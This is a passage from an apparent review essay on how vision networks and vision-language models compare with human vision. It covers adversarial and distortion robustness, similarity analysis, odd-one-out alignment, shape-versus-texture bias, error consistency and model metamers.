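Qwen2.5-VL gave similar figures, completely replacing the real object in 33.0% of pairs at 4 steps. Video was even more fragile: Qwen3-VL completely replaced the real object in 35.9% of cases when no colour value changed by more than one step.

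Sometimes the model blended the two pictures. When shown an altered photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on sunlit stone steps. The description was fluent and coherent, so nothing in it would have alerted a reader to the error.

These are worst cases, because the researchers had full access to each model, fitted the changes to it, and did not require the changes to survive compression or resizing. They still show something about what a model relies on, since a model that relied only on the visible shape of a dog would not report a cat. Earlier attempts with changes this small had mostly failed, which had made the models look robust. That a model withstands known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it uses the features people use. The results do not show whether the changes added patterns found in real photographs of cats or exploited quirks of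 the two models, as Nakkiran's alterations did. Training a new network on the altered pictures could help settle this.

Ordinary distortions are a useful complement because nobody designs them to mislead a particular model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. The main comparison covered nine open models from four families. On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the picture, these models scored between 85% and 91% with undistorted images.

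Most mild distortions made little difference, and the larger losses did not match how bad the pictures look. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Flipping the picture from top to bottom lowered it by 10.3 points and inverting the colours by 10.1, while strong resampling or warping could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 34 points. Some of these losses are reasonable, since a top-to-bottom flip changes the right answer to a question about which object is above the other. The loss from frosted-glass blur is harder to justify this way. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models depend on the exact arrangement of pixels within the small patches into which they divide a picture, and that blurring and resampling disturb it, but they did not test this directly.

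They also asked the questions without pictures. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions on academic subjects where accuracy was much lower to begin with. The models were therefore getting many of their correct answers on MMMU-Pro from the text alone. Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smaller models, did slightly better on MMMU-Pro, on average, with distorted pictures than with clear ones.

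## Comparing similarity judgements in networks and people

Blurring a picture or altering its pixels can show which features a network depends on, but not whether the network organises images the way people do. No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron in a brain, so researchers cannot compare the two number by number, but they can compare which things each represents as similar. If a person judges a panda to be more like a bear than like a truck, and a network's activations for pandas are closer to those for bears than to those for trucks, the network matches the person on that comparison. With enough comparisons, researchers can measure how closely the two match overall.

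### How the two main methods work

Representational similarity analysis compares whole patterns of activity. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Show the same images to both systems and record a pattern of activity for each image. For a network, this is usually the activations of one layer. For a brain, it is a scan or a recording from electrodes.
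2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the patterns for every pair of images.
3. Arrange each system's distances in a table with a row and a column for every image.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.

A common measure of distance is one minus the correlation between the two patterns:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(a_i, a_j)$$

The final score is often a rank correlation, which is 1 if both systems rank the pairs in the same order from most to least alike and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A set of 92 images gives 4,186 pairs.

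Psychologists often infer a person's mental representations from choices, because these representations do not come as lists of numbers. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others, thereby judging the other two to be the most similar pair. Two objects count as similar if people tend to pick the third object as the odd one out, whatever it is.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave a network the same task. For each pair of images, they multiplied the two lists of activations entry by entry and added up the products:

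$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

The network's odd one out is the image that isn't in the pair with the highest total. If the totals were 8 for a dog and a cow, 3 for the dog and a car, and 2 for the cow and the car, the odd one out would be the car.

### Different features, same table

Suppose that one system registers only shape, on a scale from 0 for a ball to 7 for something long and thin. Another registers only texture, from 0 for glass to 7 for rough bark. Both see a marble, an egg, a pine cone and a branch. These score 0, 1, 3 and 7 for shape and, as it happens, the same for texture. If the distance between two images is the difference between their scores, both systems produce this table:

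| | Marble | Egg | Pine cone | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Egg | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Pine cone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Branch | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The similarity score is 1, the highest possible, although the systems share no features. They would also agree on every odd-one-out choice. Given the marble, the egg and the pine cone, for example, both would pick the pine cone.

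To tell the systems apart, we need images of things that are long and smooth, or round and rough. We can keep the marble and the branch, and replace the other two with a glass rod (7 for shape, 0 for texture) and a rolled-up hedgehog (0 for shape, 7 for texture).

| Pair | Distance by shape | Distance by texture |
|---|---|---|
| Marble and glass rod | 7 | 0 |
| Marble and hedgehog | 0 | 7 |
| Marble and branch | 7 | 7 |
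| Glass rod and hedgehog | 7 | 7 |
| Glass rod and branch | 0 | 7 |
| Hedgehog and branch | 7 | 0 |

The score falls from 1 to −0.5, even though neither system has changed. Given the marble, the rod and the hedgehog, the shape system now picks the rod and the texture system picks the hedgehog.

Dujmović and colleagues produced false matches of this kind with real networks. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using 5,000 from each of ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, always in the same place for a given category. These copies learned to rely on the pixel alone. They classified pictures perfectly when it was present and did little better than chance when it was absent.

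For some copies, the researchers chose the ten places so that the distances between them had a correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. When the test pictures contained the pixels, these copies scored about as high on similarity to the ordinary network as another ordinary network would. Copies whose pixels were in unrelated places scored much lower.

The same method worked with brain recordings. Researchers had recorded from the visual cortex of two macaques while the animals viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. A network that recognised only a white patch of five by five pixels matched these recordings as well as a network trained on photographs did, provided that the patches were in suitable places.

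In both experiments the researchers had chosen the pixels' positions to fit the system they wanted to match, which would be an unlikely coincidence in practice. Their last experiment avoided this problem by arranging the pixels in an obvious hierarchy, with living things close together and faces close to other faces. It used 910 images in six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects. On 92 test images, a network that relied on these pixels matched scans of human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Photographs follow similar hierarchies in many ways at once. Cats and dogs, for example, probably resemble each other more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture.

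This means that a high score on one set of images is weak evidence of shared features. It does not show that any published match between networks and brains is false. Showing that would require finding the feature responsible for the match, which is difficult in photographs.

A low correlation between two systems' similarity tables can also be misleading, because the systems might rely on the same properties but weight them differently. Comparing whole tables can miss a property that contributes little to the overall similarities. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) simulated similarity tables built from known properties and added noise. Splitting a table into separate dimensions revealed the properties at noise levels where comparing whole tables did not.

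### Which properties count for people and networks

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues had already used dimensions to compare VGG-16 with people. The human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects in THINGS, a large database of object pictures. For the network, they simulated 20 million choices using 24,102 pictures of the same objects. They described each object by a list of non-negative numbers and adjusted these lists until the lists predicted the choices. This took 68 numbers, or dimensions, per object for people and 70 for the network.

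The correlation between the two similarity tables was moderate, at 0.55, and the dimensions helped explain why. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged each dimension by its highest-scoring pictures. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning that they concerned what an object is or is for, such as being food. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mix of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

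Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. The best-matched pairs had correlations of up to 0.80. In one animal-related pair, however, some animals scored high on the human dimension but very low on the network's, where cages and mesh scored high. Labelling the network's dimension "animal" would therefore not be quite accurate. Mahner and colleagues also found many cases in which people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions, so comparing only their choices would not have revealed the difference.

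The comparison may exaggerate how far networks are from human vision. Someone asked to pick the odd one out of a dog, a cow and a car can draw on what they know about animals and vehicles. An image classifier might be closer to the fast visual processes that recognise objects than to this considered judgement. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether those processes also have a visual bias. The result is better evidence of a difference from human concepts than of a difference from human perception.

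### Broad and narrow categories

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision model's size and design had almost no effect on its agreement with human similarity judgements, whereas its training data and training task mattered much more. Agreement also varied between concepts, with the models representing food and animals well, but not objects connected with sport or royalty.

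People also organise concepts at several levels. A poodle is a dog, an animal and a living thing, and someone may judge a dog and a fish to be alike because both are animals, even though they look different. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision models share this organisation. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people using three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contained objects from broadly different categories, fine triplets contained objects from a single category, and boundary triplets tested whether people and models could detect the boundary between categories.

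They then retrained the models in three stages. First, they adjusted the activations of a large vision model, SigLIP, with a linear transformation so that it predicted people's choices on THINGS and how divided people were. This adjusted model became the teacher. Next, they sorted ImageNet photographs into broad clusters and made triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's similarities gave a probability for keeping each pair together:

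$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where *k* is the third photograph and a smaller τ makes the choice more decisive. Finally, they trained the other models to reproduce these probabilities. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people did.

| Triplets | Original models | Retrained models | Agreement of one person with the rest |
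|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Guessing would give 33.3%, so the weakest original model was hardly better than chance on coarse triplets. The retrained models could exceed the figure for people because a model that learns the typical choice will match the majority more often than an individual with quirks.

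Retraining changed which things the models treated as alike. One of the original models placed lizards near some plants and fruit, probably because of their colour, texture or background, while the retrained version placed them near other animals. The retrained models also tended to be less certain about coarse triplets that people took longer to judge, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51, compared with −0.01 to 0.18 for the original models. When the models had to learn new categories from a single example of each, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons.

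The success of the first stage suggests that the original SigLIP already had information about the broad categories. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the directions in a network's activations, but it cannot add information about a picture. After this adjustment, the teacher matched 61.7% of choices on THINGS, where the best possible score is about 67%. The information must therefore have been in the original activations, but with too little influence on the similarities. However, the researchers' similarity measure counts every direction equally, while the later parts of a network may give some directions more weight than others.

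Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, reached a similar result without training on human similarity judgements. They took an existing network's activations for all the ImageNet training photographs, found the direction along which the activations varied most, and split the photographs into halves at the midpoint. Two more splits along other directions gave eight classes. They then trained new networks to recognise these eight classes instead of the usual 1,000.

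The eight-class network agreed with human similarity judgements better than its 1,000-class counterpart for 82% of the THINGS concepts. It also agreed with them better than every existing model tested, including CLIP. A network trained on broad classes with 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them. The classes had to be meaningful, since classes based on raw pixel values did not have this effect on agreement with brain recordings. They could be defined by hand instead of derived from another network. Eight classes based on whether something is natural or artificial, large or small, and found indoors or outdoors also led to better agreement with human similarity judgements than the 1,000 classes did.

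A different training task reduces the gap, which makes it less likely that the visual bias is built into networks. The eight-class network had the highest similarity score, even though it was not trained to tell a panda from a gibbon unless the two fell in different classes. A network can therefore score well without being trained to make narrow distinctions, whereas people can make both broad and narrow ones.

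### Models that use language

Systems that handle both images and text can answer questions about similarity directly. On the triplets from 473 people, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models, but did much worse than the retrained ones.

On a narrower subject, such systems came closer to people. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 pictures of rocks of 30 types. They asked several models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and turned each model's ratings into a map with eight dimensions. They then rotated and stretched each map to fit one based on human ratings, and compared the dimensions one by one. Correlations for lightness were between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four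 models they studied most closely. The models matched people least well on hue, from red to green, with correlations of 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When GPT-4o's map had ten dimensions, its correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings did contain information about hue, but the eight-dimensional map left most of it out.

They then used the maps to predict how people would sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave better predictions than the map based on people's own similarity ratings. Most pairs had received only one or two human ratings, which made the human map noisy and helps explain this result. Psychologists studying how people categorise rocks can evidently use GPT-4o's ratings in place of human ones. But these ratings are answers to a question, so they do not show that the activations behind them have the same structure.

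Language models can do a version of the task without pictures. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) chose 128 objects from THINGS, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers and measured how much of a human map it could explain. The human map came from the odd-one-out choices of 12,340 people.

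Models further trained to follow instructions agreed with people significantly more than models without this training (*t* = 5.11). Model size and training on images as well as text each had only a limited influence. The limited influence of images suggests that a model can learn much about how people judge the similarity of things such as lions and banjos from text alone. The advantage of instruction training is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned only to continue text may answer questions about similarity badly even if its internal states group lions with other animals. Comparing activations would avoid this problem, but Studdiford and colleagues point out that no one has a general way to decide which activations to compare across so many model designs.

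### Similarity depends on context

All of these methods give each pair of objects a single similarity value, but people's judgements change with context. For example, a horse-drawn cart is like a canoe when we are thinking about transport, and like a dog when we are thinking about animals.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, tried to build this into vision models. They used an existing experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. From each trial they made triplets consisting of the two chosen pictures and one of the rest, with the central picture as context. The model had to identify the picture that the person had not chosen. Its similarities depended on the context picture *c*:

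$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

Here *x* is the adjusted list of activations for a picture, and *A<sub>c</sub>* is a grid of weights that the model calculates from the context. With a deer in the centre, the weights emphasise features that animals share, so the canoe becomes the odd one out instead of the dog.

The researchers used about a million triplets for training and tested the models on 125,710 others. DINOv2, a vision model that had already been through Muttenthaler and colleagues' retraining, was right 57.7% of the time. A fixed adjustment raised this to 59.8%, and weights that varied with context raised it to 68.7%. For the five other models, the context-dependent weights improved accuracy by 7.9 to 9.2 percentage points over the fixed adjustment.

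Some of the gain may come from how the researchers made the triplets. The right answer was always the picture that the person found less similar to the central one, so a model that saw the central picture could look for the one least like it. Born and colleagues acknowledge that nobody asked people whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other. Still, the cart example illustrates that a single table is only a rough summary of what people find similar, which limits how well any fixed set of distances could match their judgements.

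### Whether models are converging

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more like one another as they grow larger and more capable because they all approach the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren explain that the evidence came from comparing which pairs of inputs two models treat as alike, much as representational similarity analysis does. Larger and better models agreed with each other more, even when one handled text and the other images.

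Gröger and colleagues challenged this evidence in 2026. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's group proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, so similarity scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing more in common. For example, someone who compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best match is choosing from 144 comparisons with two 12-layer models and 2,304 with two 48-layer models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effects of size, many of the reported similarities disappeared. Those that remained were mainly in which items were close neighbours. Two models might both place pandas near bears, for example, but differ on whether pandas are nearer to ferns or to trucks.

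Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied what 162 vision models share. They used 22,248 pictures of objects to describe each model by 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. A score of 1 would mean that a dimension always reappeared, and 0 that it reappeared no more than chance would predict. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically gave about 0.84.

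People then labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions. They could find no meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared, 80% of which were at least partly semantic. The unshared dimensions, which were more visual or had no clear meaning, contributed just as much to each model's similarities as the shared ones did, which fits the visual bias found in VGG-16. The shared half of a model's dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices slightly better than the other half (42% against 37%), but both were far below the ceiling of about 67%.

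Neither the models' size nor their accuracy on ImageNet predicted how much they had in common, which counts against the idea that better vision models converge. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. But the models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, and the test pictures showed everyday objects, so human interests could explain some of the agreement.

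### What a high score establishes

Landau and Keren point out that even a genuine match would not show what the matching states represent, so the disjunction problem remains. For example, two classifiers that both recognised pandas by the same fine pattern of pixels could agree closely on which photographs are alike without either representing pandas. Landau and Keren therefore also want evidence of how each network uses the matching states.

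Holism is the view that a state gets its content from its relations to the system's other states. If holism is true, two systems with the same pattern of similarities represent the same things by definition, and the problem does not arise. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern depends on which images are used. On a simple version of holism, the shape system and the texture system would have the same representations when shown the egg and the pine cone, but different ones when shown the glass rod and the hedgehog. A holist could insist on comparing the systems across every possible image, but no experiment can do that.

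If a network scores high for agreement with people on a varied set of images, its similarities are a reasonable guide to people's judgements about other images of that sort. Such predictions can be useful whatever the network represents, as the study of rocks shows.

To conclude that a network and a person rely on the same property, researchers need images whose grouping depends on which of the likely properties is used. For example, a researcher who thinks that both group pictures by whether they show an animal, rather than by whether they show fur, could add a hairless cat and a fur hat to the set.

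## Comparing the errors and confusions of networks and people

Comparing the mistakes of a network and a person is another way to find out whether they rely on the same property. Accuracy alone reveals little about this, because the two can name the same number of photographs correctly even if one goes by outlines and the other by fur. Outlines and fur nearly always indicate the same answer in ordinary photographs, so the difference shows up only in unusual pictures or in the photographs that one of them gets wrong.

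Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that systems with the same strategy should fail on the same pictures, but that shared failures may also come from different strategies. Similarly, two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different methods.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons for categories such as cat, elephant and car. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score leaves out answers that match neither:

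$$\text{share of shape choices} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 labelled the cat "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

Much of networks' preference for texture over shape comes from their training pictures. A network can do well on ImageNet with little use of overall shape. One that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, still had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects, a ResNet-50 trained on the results chose shape over texture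 81% of the time.

Some large models now choose shape about as often as people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists shape-choice rates of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and 99% for Imagen, an image generator that researchers used as a classifier. The rate is only 60% for a large version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP.

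These scores can be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also unclear, and people often disagree about which texture they contain. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suspect that the icons encouraged people to match shapes. The texture also fills the background, which favours texture choices. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

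Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, and measured how high each network ranked the right label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. The two tests measure different things, since a network may be able to use shape when a picture contains only shape but still follow texture when the two conflict.

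Even a network that prefers shape may not use it as people do. Baker and colleagues found in 2018 that networks could recognise some silhouettes, such as a camel's. The networks did worse when the outline was jagged than when its parts were in the wrong places, while people did worse when the parts were misplaced. The networks apparently relied on small pieces of outline, and people on the overall shape.

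### Whether they fail on the same pictures

Error consistency measures whether two systems fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracies predict. If systems *i* and *j* are right with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*, and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

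Error consistency, κ, compares the observed share with the expected one:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 1 means the systems fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so the expected agreement *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.68. If both are in fact wrong on 5 pictures, both are right on 65, so the observed agreement *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.70 and the error consistency κ is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. If both are wrong on 9 pictures, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.78 and κ is about 0.31.

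Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found similar values with the pictures whose shape and texture disagree. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50 and 0.066 between a person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. The two networks agreed closely with each other (0.711). The networks' consistency with people was also near zero for line drawings. On both sets of pictures, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people.

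A low κ can reflect only a difference in accuracy. If a person is right on 95 of 100 pictures and a network on 60, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even if the network also fails on every picture the person gets wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency between networks and people to differences in accuracy.

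The measure is also noisy. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated that even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty interval around κ is about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed earlier results for 52 models and found that people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but many differences between models were too small to be reliable.

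Larger models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. On a standard set of distorted and altered pictures, Wolff and colleagues report an average κ of 0.43 between people. Between models and people, κ was 0.26 for ViT-22B, 0.28 for OpenCLIP and 0.31 for Imagen. ViT-22B chooses shape far more often than OpenCLIP but is no more consistent with people, so a model that agrees with people on one test may not agree with them on the other. *LAION-C* (2025), a harder set of distortions designed for models trained on pictures from the web, gave values from 0.15 to 0.45.

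*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that κ ignores which wrong answer a system gives. If a person mistakes a panda for a bear and a network mistakes it for a bath towel, κ counts this as agreement. Researchers therefore also need to compare confusions, that is, which categories each system mistakes for which.

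### Pictures that look the same only to a network

Two different stimuli are metamers for a system if it responds to them identically. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a photograph, started from random noise, and adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same activations:

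$$\min_{x'} \frac{\lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert}{\lVert a(x) \rVert}$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *x′* is the adjusted noise and *a* gives the activations at the chosen layer. Every later layer then responds to both in nearly the same way, and the network gives them the same label.

If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when naming objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer. Feather and colleagues asked people to choose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did not require the two pictures to look identical, because people notice many details that do not affect what they call an object.

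People could recognise many metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell for later layers and was near chance for the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, including some trained on much larger image sets. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Metamers for two networks trained to recognise speech sounded like noise to people.

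A network can respond differently to pictures that people see as the same (adversarial examples) and identically to pictures that people see as entirely different (metamers). These two problems are partly separate. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among networks trained this way, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Training on repainted pictures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make metamers any easier to recognise.

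Many of the differences that a network ignores are specific to that network. Metamers that other networks could recognise also tended to be recognisable to people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes metamers made to match several networks at once. Matching several networks can make metamers more recognisable, but it did not do so for groups of vision transformers.

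### Whether good predictions show human-like vision

Despite these differences, deep networks predict brain recordings and some human errors well enough that many neuroscientists have called them the best models of human vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that good predictions do not show that networks work the way human vision does. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, though the two work differently. A network that responds to texture may predict the activity of brain cells that respond to shape, much as the network that detected only a white patch matched the recordings from macaques.

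The rankings can also change with the dataset. Brain-Score, which publicly ranks networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data, used two sets of recordings from the primary visual cortex. One network ranked in the top 10 on one set but outside the top 110 on the other. Even untrained networks often predict brain data fairly well.

Bowers and colleagues call instead for controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of a picture and see whether people and networks react the same way. In most of the experiments they review, the reactions differ. For example, people find it harder to tell whether one short line is to the left or right of another when a square surrounds both lines. Adding more squares makes the task easier again, probably because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Standard networks do not show this effect.

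In *Let's move forward*, one of the commentaries published alongside the article, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model. They argue that a theory of vision should work on any image, whereas many psychological models explain only a few specially made stimuli. They also began turning the experiments into public tests. On one test of shape perception, some networks already matched people as closely as the noise in the human data allowed. Two of the other studies had no human results to compare with the networks' results, so they could not show a difference between networks and people.

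In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept many of the differences but regard them as describing networks at one point in time. For instance, networks used to rely more on texture than on shape, and some now rely more on shape. Wichmann and colleagues also see no reason to expect a network trained to label still photographs to reproduce every finding about human vision. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) make a related point in the title of their commentary, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. On this view, one network's failure is not evidence against all possible networks.

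In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues say they do not want researchers to abandon deep networks. They also reject the idea that a serious model must be able to take any image as input.

The replies are most convincing about what researchers should do next. The lack of a better model does not answer the original objection, because the best available model can still work very differently from human vision. The test of shape perception is a better answer because it compares networks with people on a specific property. It also shows that some of the listed differences may depend on which network researchers choose.

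### Adversarial images shown to people

People may respond to adversarial images too, which would weaken the contrast with networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone used pictures that look like static or abstract patterns but networks confidently label as familiar objects. They asked people to guess which of two labels a machine had given each picture. In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

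Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers challenged this result in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They reanalysed the data, ran five further experiments, and found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and depended on the pictures and the design of the experiment. With only two labels to choose from, someone can pick the network's label from a vague resemblance, for example by matching yellow and black stripes to "school bus" rather than "cello" without seeing a bus. People did not agree with the networks at all on pictures made by some methods.

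Other experiments used photographs with small changes, like the altered panda. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs in ways that fooled several networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people choose the wrong category more often. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they wanted at two versions of a photograph, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the altered version slightly more than half the time, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps in 255.

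People are therefore somewhat sensitive to at least some of the patterns that fool networks, but the effect is far smaller. They show only a slight preference between two pictures, whereas GoogLeNet was nearly certain about the gibbon.

### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that different behaviour need not reflect different abilities. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. A person may fail to respond to a faint pattern because the eye cannot pick it up, and a classifier may call static an armadillo because it has no label for static. Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar limits and comparable tasks. The experiments in which people guess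 a machine's label do this by letting them choose only from the machine's labels.

Wolff and colleagues gave a network some of the limits of human eyesight. People take in little of a picture's fine detail when they see it for only 200 milliseconds, as in the standard tests. The researchers therefore blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, without retraining it. They also tried shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again, because Imagen works with pictures of that size.

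| | Shape choices | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

OpenCLIP's weights were the same throughout, so it could already recognise many of the shapes but relied more on texture when the pictures were sharp. The blur that worked best was close to the one that best approximates human vision at 200 milliseconds. Part of the difference between people and networks in earlier tests thus came from the eye. However, blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which makes a higher κ possible, so more human-like features may not explain all of the gain in consistency.

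People can plainly see that the noise differs from the photograph, but the network treats the two alike, so eye resolution does not explain the metamers in the same way. Making the metamers smoother helped people recognise them, but less than adversarial training did.

Viewing time also affects how people compare with networks. Tests usually show pictures briefly because standard networks process each picture in a single pass, whereas people can look again. Ollikka and colleagues (2024) found that humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses when given enough time. But longer viewing makes error consistency hard to measure, because people make few mistakes and more of those come from lapses of attention.

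People and networks also learn from very different material. ImageNet consists of labelled still photographs, while a child sees moving objects, handles them, and begins with blurred vision. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human eyesight during training, and the resulting networks relied more on shape. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), language guidance during training also makes vision models rely more on shape.

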